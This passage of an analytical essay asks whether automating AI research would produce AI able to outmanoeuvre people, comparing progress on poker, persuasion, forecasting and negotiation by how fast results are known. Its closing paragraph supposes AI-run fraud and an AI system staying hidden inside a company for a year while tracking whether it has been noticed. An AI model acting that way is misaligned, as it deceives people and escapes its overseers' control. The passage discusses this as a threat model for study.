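Tadepalli's remaining objection matters most for whether AI could outwit people. METR's study of how far AI is automating AI research did not address whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon be followed by a system superhuman at everything else. Lifland and colleagues model that step as another research milestone. People who expect slower progress think it depends on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data on other kinds of work.

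That view has some support. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI capabilities and found it mainly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without outside tools and that companies haven't focused on in training. But that test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change.

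METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and software were all between 50 and 200 minutes and doubling every two to six months. Every one of those tests has an answer key, so the similar pace of improvement across them is no evidence that negotiation or deception is improving at the same rate.

Vague instructions, at least, seem to be less of an obstacle than before. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. But these were coding tasks, and a person or a program can usually tell quickly whether code works.

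Some of the gaps that matter for outmanoeuvring people have closed faster than others. The table compares the pace of progress on several skills with the time it takes to find out whether an attempt worked.

| Skill | When the result is known | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Poker against a strong program | seconds | losses per 100 hands fell from 136 big blinds (GPT-4, 2023) to 16 (GPT-5.3) |
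| Persuading a stranger in a short chat | minutes | ahead of elite debaters |
| Designing a useful AI evaluation | after experts review it | from "clearly below" METR's bar to "borderline" in a year |
| Forecasting public events | weeks or months | from well behind professionals to a tie in about a year |
| Learning a rival's habits over many meetings | after each meeting | nobody has measured it |
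| Winning a long dispute with an organisation | months or years | nobody has measured it |

Quick feedback helps, but forecasting shows that it isn't essential. Unlike most kinds of strategy, forecasting has a large public archive of questions with known answers. A developer can test a model on thousands of events that happened after its training data ends, without waiting for new ones. Similar records are scarce for negotiation and deception, because companies seldom publish what each side privately wanted and successful con artists don't publish their methods.

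Where no archive exists, waiting for results limits the gain from faster research. Suppose half the time it takes to improve at a skill goes on research and half on waiting. Making research ten times as fast then cuts the total time to 55%, a speed-up of only 1.8 times, and even instant research would only double the speed. If waiting takes up only a tenth of the time, the same tenfold gain in research speed makes improvement 5.3 times as fast. A superhuman AI researcher would therefore close some gaps much sooner than others, even if it were equally good at research on all of them.

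Running many attempts at once can make up for some of the time spent waiting for results. This is possible when a company's agents negotiate with a million customers, but governments face too few coups for it to help much there.

An AI system that was good enough at AI research might get around the shortage of examples by finding methods that learn from far fewer of them. People show that such learning is possible, since an experienced lawyer has handled perhaps a few hundred negotiations and learned a good deal from them. This is the strongest reason to think that automating AI research would eventually produce systems that are good at strategy too. It also makes Bostrom's idea that one skill can be used to acquire the others something people could test. If models begin to learn an unfamiliar negotiating game from a handful of rounds as well as people do, slow feedback will do much less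 to preserve the advantages people still have.

Some schemes don't need the slow skills. Fraud needs only short-lived persuasion, which models can already provide, and the fraudster soon finds out whether the money has arrived. By contrast, a system trying to stay hidden inside a company for a year would need to know whether anyone had noticed it, and people who had noticed would have good reason to conceal that from it.
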